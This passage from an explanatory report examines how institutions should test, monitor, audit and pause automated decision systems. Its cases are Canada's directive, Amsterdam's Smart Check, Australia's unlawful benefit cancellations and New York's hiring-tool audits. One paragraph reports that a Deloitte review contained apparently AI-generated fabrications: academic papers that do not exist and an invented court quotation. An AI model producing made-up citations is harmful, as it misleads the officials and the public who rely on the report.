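| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent reviewers with authority and support, check the input data it controls, keep logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people about the system's use | Her reviewer gets training and the power to restore her payment |
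| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the effect on people's rights before use | The agency considers what a stopped payment would do to her |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's part in a harmful decision and the decision's main elements | The agency tells her that her changing hours led to the flag |

The user and the maker of a system are each responsible mostly for what they control. For example, the vendor can put the error rate on the reviewer's screen, but only the agency can give him more than four minutes to act on it. Duties under the Act also shift with control, so a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Whether loosening a threshold counts as a substantial modification would depend largely on whether the vendor's original assessment had allowed for it. An agency that commissions a system and puts it into service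 under its own name is the provider from the start.

The agency's explanation to Ruth may be only as good as the information it gets from the vendor, and Article 86 gives her no right to question the vendor herself. Six months is a short time to keep logs, since HMRC and the Australian government, in its Robodebt scheme, both asked people about events from years earlier. Other laws may require institutions to keep records for longer.

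None of these duties helps a claimant yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed their start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will not give Ruth a right to compensation.

### When defective software does damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but they have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume some of it. The manufacturer can also be liable for a later update under its control, and no contract can exclude its liability to the injured person.

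These rules would not help Ruth recover her late fees and borrowing costs, because the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for things used only for work. A patient could claim if defective software gave her the wrong dose of radiation. Someone who loses only money, privacy or a fair chance at a job cannot, and that includes most people whom an institution wrongly refuses or accuses. If the stopped payment made Ruth clinically depressed, she might have a claim against the vendor, but she would still have to show that a flag within the advertised error rate made the product defective.

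A second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with other kinds of loss. People suing over somebody's fault could have asked a court to order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. Ruth would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, but she could have used the court to get the records that the vendor and the agency each held. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Ruth must therefore rely on national law to get the records, and that law varies by country.

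## What should an institution show before it uses a system?

If the agency had been required to produce its main records before launch, Ruth would depend less on a court to get them. The agency's staff would have learned about the false flags while the plan was still easy to change.

### Six things to establish

An institution should first show that it has legal authority. The law must let it make the decision, and must also let software make or contribute to that decision. Australian social security law has allowed computers to make decisions since 2001, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) found 46 instances of similar authority in acts of Parliament. These provisions did not make Robodebt lawful, because its use of income averaging broke the law whether a person or a computer did the calculation. The department also warns that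 a program may apply fixed criteria where a statute expects an official to use discretion.

The agency should also define the system's purpose narrowly enough that people could tell if it failed. "Reduce fraud" is too easy to meet, since almost any system that flags people will catch some fraud. A better goal is "find more fraud per file than staff do now, and stop fewer honest people's payments", because the system could fail either part.

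Evidence of accuracy has to come from tests on the people the system will judge. Suppose 50,000 of the agency's honest claimants work irregular shifts like Ruth, and the system flags 20% of them. They make up about 5% of honest claimants but receive 10,000 false flags, a fifth of the total. The overall false-flag rate is still 5%, so the vendor's accuracy figure would not reveal the problem.

The agency needs the same figures for its existing process. If it doesn't measure how often staff wrongly suspect people before it introduces the system, it may never know whether the system is an improvement.

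Finally, the institution needs a named owner with the power to change the threshold or switch the system off, and plans for appeals and shutdown. The shutdown plan should state which results would end the project and ensure that enough experienced staff remain to do the work by hand. HMRC's travel-data programme lacked both an owner and enough experienced staff.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has required much of this since 2019, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive is government policy, not an act of Parliament, and it makes a senior official in each department responsible for complying.

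Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies even if a person makes the final decision. A score or recommendation that an officer sees along the way is enough, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so the directive would cover Ruth's flag. It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, systems from before April 2020 that nobody has significantly changed, and programs that only do calculations or apply clear legal rules. Robodebt's averaging is better read as replacing an officer's judgment about when somebody had earned the money, though its managers might have called it a calculation.

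A department covered by the directive goes through five steps:

1. When it starts to design the system, it answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77.
2. It converts the risk score to a percentage, which sets one of four impact levels. If it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it first takes 15% off the risk score.
3. It meets the requirements for that level.
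4. Before launch, it answers the questions again for the system it actually built, and publishes the results.
5. It updates the answers on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

These were the main differences between the levels in the 2023 version of the directive:

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
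| Likely effect | Little or none | Moderate, usually reversible | High, can be hard to reverse | Very high, often irreversible |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
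| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

The scoring can produce odd results. Suppose Ruth's agency scores 90 risk points, or 53%. That puts its system at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the agency also earns 62 safeguard points, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system at Level II, where software may stop payments by itself. A safer system may need fewer checks, but many of the safeguard points are for things like consultation and privacy, which don't show that the flags are right.

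The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department can therefore get a lower risk score by not investigating a risk. If the agency had never looked into matters worth six of its 90 points, it would score 84, just under 50%, and reach Level II without any safeguards.

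### Has Canada followed its own rules?

Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that the only published assessment came from the Treasury Board. More followed, but the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of those published concerned the immigration department. IT departments often ran the early assessments without knowing much about the law or the people affected.

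Canada had no government-wide list of the systems in use until November 2025, so nobody could calculate a compliance rate before then. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems to have known that it was relying on trust. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance, and that the Secretariat publish a summary every year. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply (*SCITUS*, 2026), so it is too early to judge the results.

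A department can also have the right documents and fail to address problems in them. Ontario has its own AI directive, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a facial recognition system that checks people's identity for online services. The vendor's test reports had gaps that the ministry had not addressed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

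In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers were already doing this, but more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records or visit applicants' homes unannounced, and an investigation may delay payments. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

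The city chose a kind of model whose scores people can trace to particular facts. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultants Deloitte all approved.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. Its criticism persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it thought that made the algorithm disproportionate.

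The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce the investigators' prejudices. To check, staff ran it on about eleven months of recent applications and had experts recheck those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

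How unfair the first model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for it:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
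| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. This can happen because the two groups had different recorded rates of problems. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications in this data needed investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. When the rates differ, making an imperfect model fairer by one measure tends to make it less fair by another. The recorded rates may also reflect past prejudice.

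Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving more weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had been fine and less to those whose applications had problems. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the retraining had widened a gap the city had not checked for, between full-time parents and everyone else.

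In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It led to more investigations but was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The project's staff wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

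### Did the testing work?

The trial served its purpose, because the city stopped before it had used the model for years on tens of thousands of people. But in earlier tests, the model had appeared fair and accurate, and the live results contradicted both findings.

One cause was that more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this led the city to set the threshold too low, and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 women and 66 men, the gap would be about 21%. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the model treated men and women identically.

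The staff who wanted another year had a reasonable case, but Groot Wassink had a better one, because the city had to show that the system was fair and after four years it could not. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers still screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced caseworkers in the screening, which would have left the city unable to compare the two directly.

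Some objections did not depend on the results. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, questioned whether a government should use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do. More testing could not have settled that question, or the Participation Council's question of whether 3% fraud justifies scoring every applicant. These are political questions, but city council members heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

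Smart Check is therefore decent evidence that testing can stop a bad system, though it only weakly supports the conclusion that no fraud model could pass. It also suggests trying such models first where mistakes do little harm. For example, De Zwart proposed an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, and a mistake there would mean that somebody got an unnecessary letter.

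Stopping the pilot also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

### Public registers

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe systems that they use or are developing, has an entry for Smart Check titled *Researchworthiness*. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. It still lists the advantages that Amsterdam expected, including more equal treatment and better selection than staff could manage, but it omits the pilot's results. A reader could easily conclude that the city had given up a system that worked.

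The UK has required central government departments to publish similar records since 2024. Such a rule might have revealed the Home Office's visa tool sooner. Disclosure is much patchier in Australia. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the country's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies legally authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any.

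Canada's first government-wide register, published in November 2025, covers 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Officials compiled it partly from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, which suggests that the government had not been keeping track of its own systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. They also found that the entries described the technology but not the judgment and training that staff need to operate it. They warn that such registers may offer "visibility without contestability". Someone like Ruth might find her agency's model on the list and still not know how to dispute her flag.

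This objection is right about registers that only list systems, but Amsterdam's fuller disclosure let the public learn that its model wrongly flagged parents more often. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city gave journalists several versions of the model and its documentation. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This method requires some trust, because the city could have falsified the totals, but other institutions could copy it without publishing anyone's file.

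Disclosure also works better when somebody has to answer questions about it. Groot Wassink was already thinking about having to answer to the city council, and later told it that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had defended a biased pilot.

### Australia's unfinished framework

In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations about automation, both of which ask the government only to "consider" acting. Australia has since produced several proposals but no general law.

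| Proposal | What it would require | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 17.1 | One legal framework for automated government services, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations online, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts | The government agreed to consider legislation and began consulting in November 2024 |
| Recommendation 17.2 | A body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use | The government agreed to consider it while it develops the framework |
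| Government commitment, July 2026 | A framework for fair, accurate and transparent decisions by federal agencies | The Attorney-General is to lead the work |
| Kate Chaney's bill | Disclosure of where agencies automate decisions, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review | She introduced it on 7 September 2026 as a private member's bill, without government sponsorship |

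Kate Chaney, a member of the House of Representatives, wants one standard for the whole government. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she argues that the government's promised fix for aged-care assessments covers only results that are "clearly incorrect" and would not prevent the same problem in disability support or another agency.

A government bill on the national disability insurance scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a judgment. The bill would provide the legal authority that Robodebt lacked, but Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, says it would also make automated decisions harder to review. Parliament could authorise the most difficult kind of automation before it has agreed on general safeguards.

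The safeguards in recommendation 17.1 would probably not have stopped Robodebt by themselves. People could already appeal, and critics understood the averaging formula by early 2017. None of the three conditions requires an agency to test a system before using it. An auditor like the one in recommendation 17.2 might have done more by comparing a few hundred averaged debts with real payslips, if it could do this before the letters went out and the department had to act on its findings.

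## How can errors be found while a system is running?

A system can pass every test before launch and start producing errors later, because the vendor updates the software, people's working lives change or parliament amends the law. If the payslip reader at Ruth's agency began to put night shifts in the wrong week, the reviewers would see no sign of a fault on their screens. To notice the error, the agency would need good records of individual cases and somebody who looks for patterns in them.

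### What to record

For each flagged claim, the agency should keep enough information to reconstruct the decision.

| Record | Ruth's file | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The hours she declared and the hours the payslip reader extracted | Whether a fact was wrong before it reached the model |
| Version | The model, threshold and payslip reader in use that day | Whether the errors began with an update |
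| Output | Her score and the flag | Whether the model or the reviewer made the mistake |
| Reviewer's action | Confirmed after four minutes | Whether anyone really examined the file |
| Reasons | "Hours changed three times" | Whether the reviewer considered anything besides the flag |
| Final result | Payment restored after six weeks | Whether the flag was false |

The final result is the easiest part of the record to lose, because a different team may restore the payment weeks later in a different database. The agency also needs the inputs and scores of people it did not flag, or it cannot study whom the system missed. These records contain private details about a million claims, so the agency should limit who can open them and delete them once nobody needs them for an appeal or an audit.

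### What the numbers can hide

An override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. Reviewers at Ruth's agency override 34% of flags, but 86% of flags are false, so they leave most of the false ones in place. A low override rate can mean either that the flags are accurate or that reviewers are inattentive, but a sudden drop in the month that managers raise the quota is worth investigating.

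Successful appeals can be an even more misleading measure of errors. Of the 37,700 people whose payments stop, 29,700 are honest. If one in ten of these honest people appealed and won, the agency would count 2,970 mistakes and could report that 92% of its decisions stood, although 79% were wrong. If the agency made the appeal form harder to find, fewer people would appeal and the reported figure would rise further.

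A group's error rate depends on which total the agency divides by. People with irregular shifts receive only about a fifth of all false flags, but the system wrongly flags 20% of the honest claimants among them, compared with 4.2% of other honest claimants. The agency also has to think of checking a group in the first place, which Amsterdam failed to do with parents.

A total can hide a change that affects only one group. The agency produces about 1,100 flags a week, including about 190 false flags on people with irregular shifts. If a faulty update raised those 190 to 300, the weekly total would grow by only a tenth, which staff might mistake for a busy week. A chart of flags by type of work would show the jump, and the version records would link it to the update.

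### Checking a sample

To learn what share of its flags are false, the agency can thoroughly recheck a random sample. The number of files it needs, n, depends on the share it expects to be false, p, and the margin of error it will accept, e:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if the agency drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give an estimate within the margin of the true value. With p = 0.86 and a margin of three percentage points (e = 0.03), the agency needs about 514 files. If it had no estimate of p, it would use 0.5, which gives the largest sample, about 1,070 files.

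Checking 514 files at an hour each would cost about £15,400 in staff time. But an hour's work leaves one false flag in ten unresolved. If staff counted those flags as correct, they would estimate the share of false flags at about 77%, far outside the margin of error. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, so staff would have to keep working on the hardest files until they had an answer.

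The 2,000 fraudulent claims the system missed are among the 942,500 it did not flag, so the agency would learn nothing about them by checking flagged claims, even if it checked all 57,500 perfectly. A random sample of 514 unflagged claims would contain about one of the missed frauds. To estimate the share of unflagged claims that are fraudulent to within 0.1 percentage points, the agency would have to check about 8,100 of them. It would find about 17 frauds and could then estimate that the system had missed between 1,100 and 2,900. Nearly everyone it checked would be honest, so it should keep paying them during the check. The results also matter for the next version of the model, which will probably keep missing the same kinds of fraud if the vendor trains it only on claims the old one flagged.

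### Outcomes nobody can observe

Someone can look up Ruth's hours, but other decisions prevent anyone from getting the evidence that would show whether they were right. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Their records show how many people they were wrong to accept but not how many they were wrong to reject, so a system that rejects far too many people can look excellent.

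The employer can find out more by ignoring the software's decisions for a few applicants chosen at random. Suppose the software rejects 10,000 applicants, and the employer interviews 200 of them without telling the interviewers who was rejected. If the interviewers would hire 30, about 15% of the rejected applicants, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 people, were probably good enough. An interview only predicts how well someone would do the job, so hiring some of the rejected applicants would be a better test. A bank could similarly make small loans to a random share of people just below its cut-off, though some would default, which would hurt them as well as the bank.

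Random trials are harder to defend when a mistake could endanger other people. The bail trial in Dane County randomised only whether the judge saw the score, so nobody could observe what the defendants he kept in jail would have done if released. A benefits agency could more easily run a random trial by continuing to pay a random half of flagged claimants while staff check them, then comparing the money it loses to fraud with the rent arrears it prevents.

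### One word in an Australian law

These samples might not have exposed a mistake that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) made for more than two years. Its software followed the designers' rules, but Parliament had changed the law.

Since July 2018, many Australians on unemployment benefits have been subject to the Targeted Compliance Framework. They must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private companies called providers help them find work and also record their failures to meet these requirements, which can lead to demerits. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' payment for a second. A third failure cancels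 the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

Before imposing a penalty, an officer considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that the person had none for a third failure, the computer cancelled the payment.

Until April 2022, the law provided that an official "must" cancel the payment in these cases. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official could decide against cancelling, for example because someone who missed a morning appointment had turned up later that day. But nobody changed the software, so payments were cancelled without the extra decision that the law now required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published in August, found the cancellations unlawful and reported that they affected 964 people. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025),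 published in December, counted 985 cancellations, since some people lost their payments more than once.

DEWR believed that the amendment only described what it already did. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the missing "must" in April 2021 and said a meeting was "critically important". After they met, DEWR wrote that nobody had identified any effect on Services Australia's work.

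DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that anyone had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia checked for decisions without a legal basis, but assumed that the automatic cancellations had one. Routine checks did catch some programming faults. In February 2024 they showed that fixes for two earlier errors had created a third, which wrongly penalised 73 people.

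Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023, while advising DEWR about something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. At the average rate of about 36 a month, DEWR would have cancelled roughly 350 payments in those ten months. It did not tell the Ombudsman until late November, and in February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened people with cancellation.

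The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report also examined the steps before a cancellation, and found figures that should have worried DEWR much earlier:

- Services Australia rejected 27% of the 18,170 Penalty Zone failures that it investigated between April 2022 and July 2024.
- Over three months in 2024, it found that 51% of the people it assessed were not capable of meeting the requirements in their job plans.
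- First Nations people made up 46% of those who unlawfully lost their payments, compared with 16% of people using the service.

The Ombudsman could not establish what DEWR did with information about overturned decisions. DEWR could not tell him how many of the providers' decisions people had challenged, or the outcomes of complaints about providers. DEWR first described an app that warned of suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in one provider's demerits, and later admitted that the app was unfinished. When it had too little data to judge part of a provider's performance, it rated that part "moderate", which officially meant the provider met expectations.

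### What would have caught it

The simplest protection would have been a list linking each automated step to the section of the law that authorised it. Whenever Parliament changed a section, someone would have had to find the steps linked to it and confirm in writing that they still complied.

Good case records would also have exposed the problem. From April 2022, every cancellation required both a finding that the person had no excuse and a reason for choosing to cancel. A field for that reason would have been empty for 985 cancellations. DEWR could also have measured how often a third failure without an excuse led to cancellation. The software cancelled every time, whereas officers with a real choice would probably have made some exceptions.

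A lawyer who compared ten random files with the Act could have found the fault, because it was in all of them. An agency needs hundreds of files to estimate how common an error is, but someone who knows the law may need only one to spot a wrong rule. The figures on First Nations people might have prompted officials to check, though officials could not have found the legal mistake from the figures alone. Appeals were a weak safeguard, because the template cancellation letter did not explain the decision in detail, and few people could have guessed that an official had skipped a step.

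By December 2025, DEWR and Services Australia had repaid 604 people about A$873,000 in total. The Point (2026) reports that the government has also announced A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers. The power used to make the 985 cancellations remains paused. Simon Duggan, DEWR's secretary and most senior official, writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expects it to return in the first quarter of 2027.

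Two other powers returned on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR. Officials can again suspend payments to people who refuse work, and cancel payments to people who don't re-engage within four weeks of being told to. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that more than 80,000 cancellations a year came under these rules before the pause. Economic Justice Australia, which joined the statement, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. If that is even roughly right, the 964 are a small part of the problem.

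The 2022 Act also required DEWR's secretary to create a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as fairness, privacy and human rights, but the framework is still a draft more than four years later.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that employers use to help choose people for jobs or promotion. Employers must have the software independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software, or face civil penalties, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

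The main figure in a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a discrimination claim.

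The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chose qualified people. A tool that selected at random would score about 1. If 30% of the men and 20% of the women were qualified, a tool that selected exactly those people would score 0.67. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the main issues in the Workday case.

Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), and the students found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer that expects a bad ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published results may be better than those of employers in general.

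In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The audit described enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones. The city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from DiNapoli that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints are unlikely to reveal these cases, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain about it.

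The city department promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations. The law remains in force, and in August 2026 Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the audit's findings as a guide to the law's problems. The city's oversight of its own software has a similar weakness, because it relies on agencies to report what they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that this year's list of tools was the longest yet, which could mean better reporting or just more software.

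### Who should do the checking?

| Auditor | Access | Incentives | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Usually the best, including staff, files and code | Works for the managers it may criticise | Usually needs their permission |
| Hired | Whatever the contract covers | Wants the client's next contract | The client usually decides |
| Independent, such as a state auditor or ombudsman | Can often demand documents, but must know what to ask for | Takes no fee from the institution, but has limited staff | Can usually publish on its own authority |

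New York City law treats bias auditors as independent, but employers or vendors normally choose and pay them, so they have the same incentives as other hired auditors.

The Australian government hired the consultants Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework's software. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the firm agreed the scope with DEWR, gave no legal advice and did not follow Australian auditing standards. The review also left out Services Australia's systems and human decision-making, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). It therefore could not fully examine the unlawful cancellations, which depended on how the law, the officers and the software interacted. Deloitte was still critical of its client's system. It could give no assurance about the system's decisions,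 and found that the software's logic did not match the law or the policy.

A welfare academic was able to find numerous errors in the review only because DEWR published it in August 2025. A journalist passed on the academic's concerns, and Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, demanded an explanation from Deloitte. According to Paoli (2025), the alleged AI-generated errors included academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about US$290,000. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review processes, though it maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings.

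Independent auditors also depend on information from inside the institution. The National Audit Office's report on HMRC drew on an internal audit, and the Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after an official left out crucial legal advice. An institution therefore needs staff who check cases every week and outsiders who can see the raw results of those checks, including results that managers would prefer to explain before sharing.

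### When to stop a system

Ruth's agency should decide in advance which findings will stop its system, because managers under pressure can nearly always find a reason to wait for more evidence. It could adopt four triggers:

- The law behind an automated step changes, and no lawyer has confirmed in writing that the step still complies.
- More than 90% of the flags in a quarterly sample of 514 are false.
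- The system wrongly flags honest people in one group at more than twice the rate for everyone else, and chance is an unlikely explanation.
- Staff cannot reconstruct how the agency reached a sample of its decisions.

If the true share of false flags stayed at 86%, a sample would cross the 90% limit by chance about once in 200 quarters. If the share rose to 92%, a sample would cross it about 95% of the time. Four samples a year would cost about £62,000. A stricter agency would choose a lower limit, since 86% is already bad. Ruth's agency would fail the test for groups immediately, because it wrongly flags people with irregular shifts almost five times as often as others.

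The agency could pause only part of the system, continuing to flag claims but paying people until reviewers had properly checked them. Each week, this would prevent up to 570 wrongly stopped payments and delay action on about 150 fraudulent claims. The agency can try to recover money from fraud later, but Ruth's landlord may not wait for the rent. Where software decides how much help to give, as in Australian aged care, a pause could leave people with nothing unless staff are ready to decide by hand.

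The system's owner should be able to stop it immediately, but so should someone else, because the owner is probably also responsible for the savings. In Australia, DEWR's secretary decided when to pause the cancellations and will decide when to resume them, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman can only make recommendations. The Ombudsman concluded that by waiting after it received the draft advice, DEWR had apparently left job seekers to bear the risk that it was breaking the law.

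An outside body could have the power to order a temporary pause when there is serious doubt that a system is lawful. Some paused systems might turn out to be lawful, so the order should expire after perhaps 30 days unless a court extends it. The power would be of little use unless institutions also had a duty to report suspected faults promptly. DEWR, for example, kept its doubts from the Ombudsman for more than a year.

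Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it, and should require published evidence that the fault is gone. The Antipoverty Centre and its allies, who belong to DEWR's advisory group, objected in October that they had not seen enough of this evidence. The agency should also rehearse a shutdown before it needs one. After DEWR's first pause, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a provision that it did not pause until September 2024. At the end of 2025, DEWR was still holding back cancellations by hand.

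## How can a wrongly treated person get redress?

Pausing a faulty system protects future claimants, but Ruth has already gone six weeks without her benefit. Redress means correcting the decision about her and making up for the harm it caused. She usually has to start the process herself and might reasonably give up at several points.

### Where people drop out

The agency's reviewers leave 29,700 honest people without their payments. Suppose these people get through the steps of an appeal at the following rates, which are invented:

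| Step | What can stop someone | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that software flagged them and that they can object | The letter mentions neither | 60% | 17,820 |
| Get reasons | The agency cites "a routine check" | 50% | 8,910 |
| Gather evidence | An old employer does not reply in time | 50% | 4,455 |
| Reach someone who can change the result | The helpline can only take messages | 33% | 1,485 |

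Of the 29,700 people wrongly treated, only 1,485 (5%) reach a real appeal. Even if all of them win, 28,215 mistakes remain uncorrected. Repairing the worst step, so that everyone with evidence reached an official who could restore the payment, would still let only 4,455 people (15%) win.

Ruth can insist that she declared her hours correctly without knowing that software flagged her. But if she doesn't know, she has no reason to suspect that thousands of other shift workers have the same complaint.

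Winning an appeal restores a person's benefit, normally with the missed payments. She may need to make a separate claim, with more evidence, to recover late fees and borrowing costs. If a third of the winners made that claim, the agency would compensate 495 people out of 29,700 for those costs.

### What counts as a useful explanation

An Austrian woman known in court papers as CK spent years trying to get past the second step. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet pleaded trade secrecy and lost in October 2019, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already told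 CK enough.

The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. This could hardly explain why she had been turned down for a contract costing €10 a month. The Viennese court that heard her next case suspected that the information was untrue. It appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the formula, the values the company had assigned to her, and a list of other people's scores to check them against.

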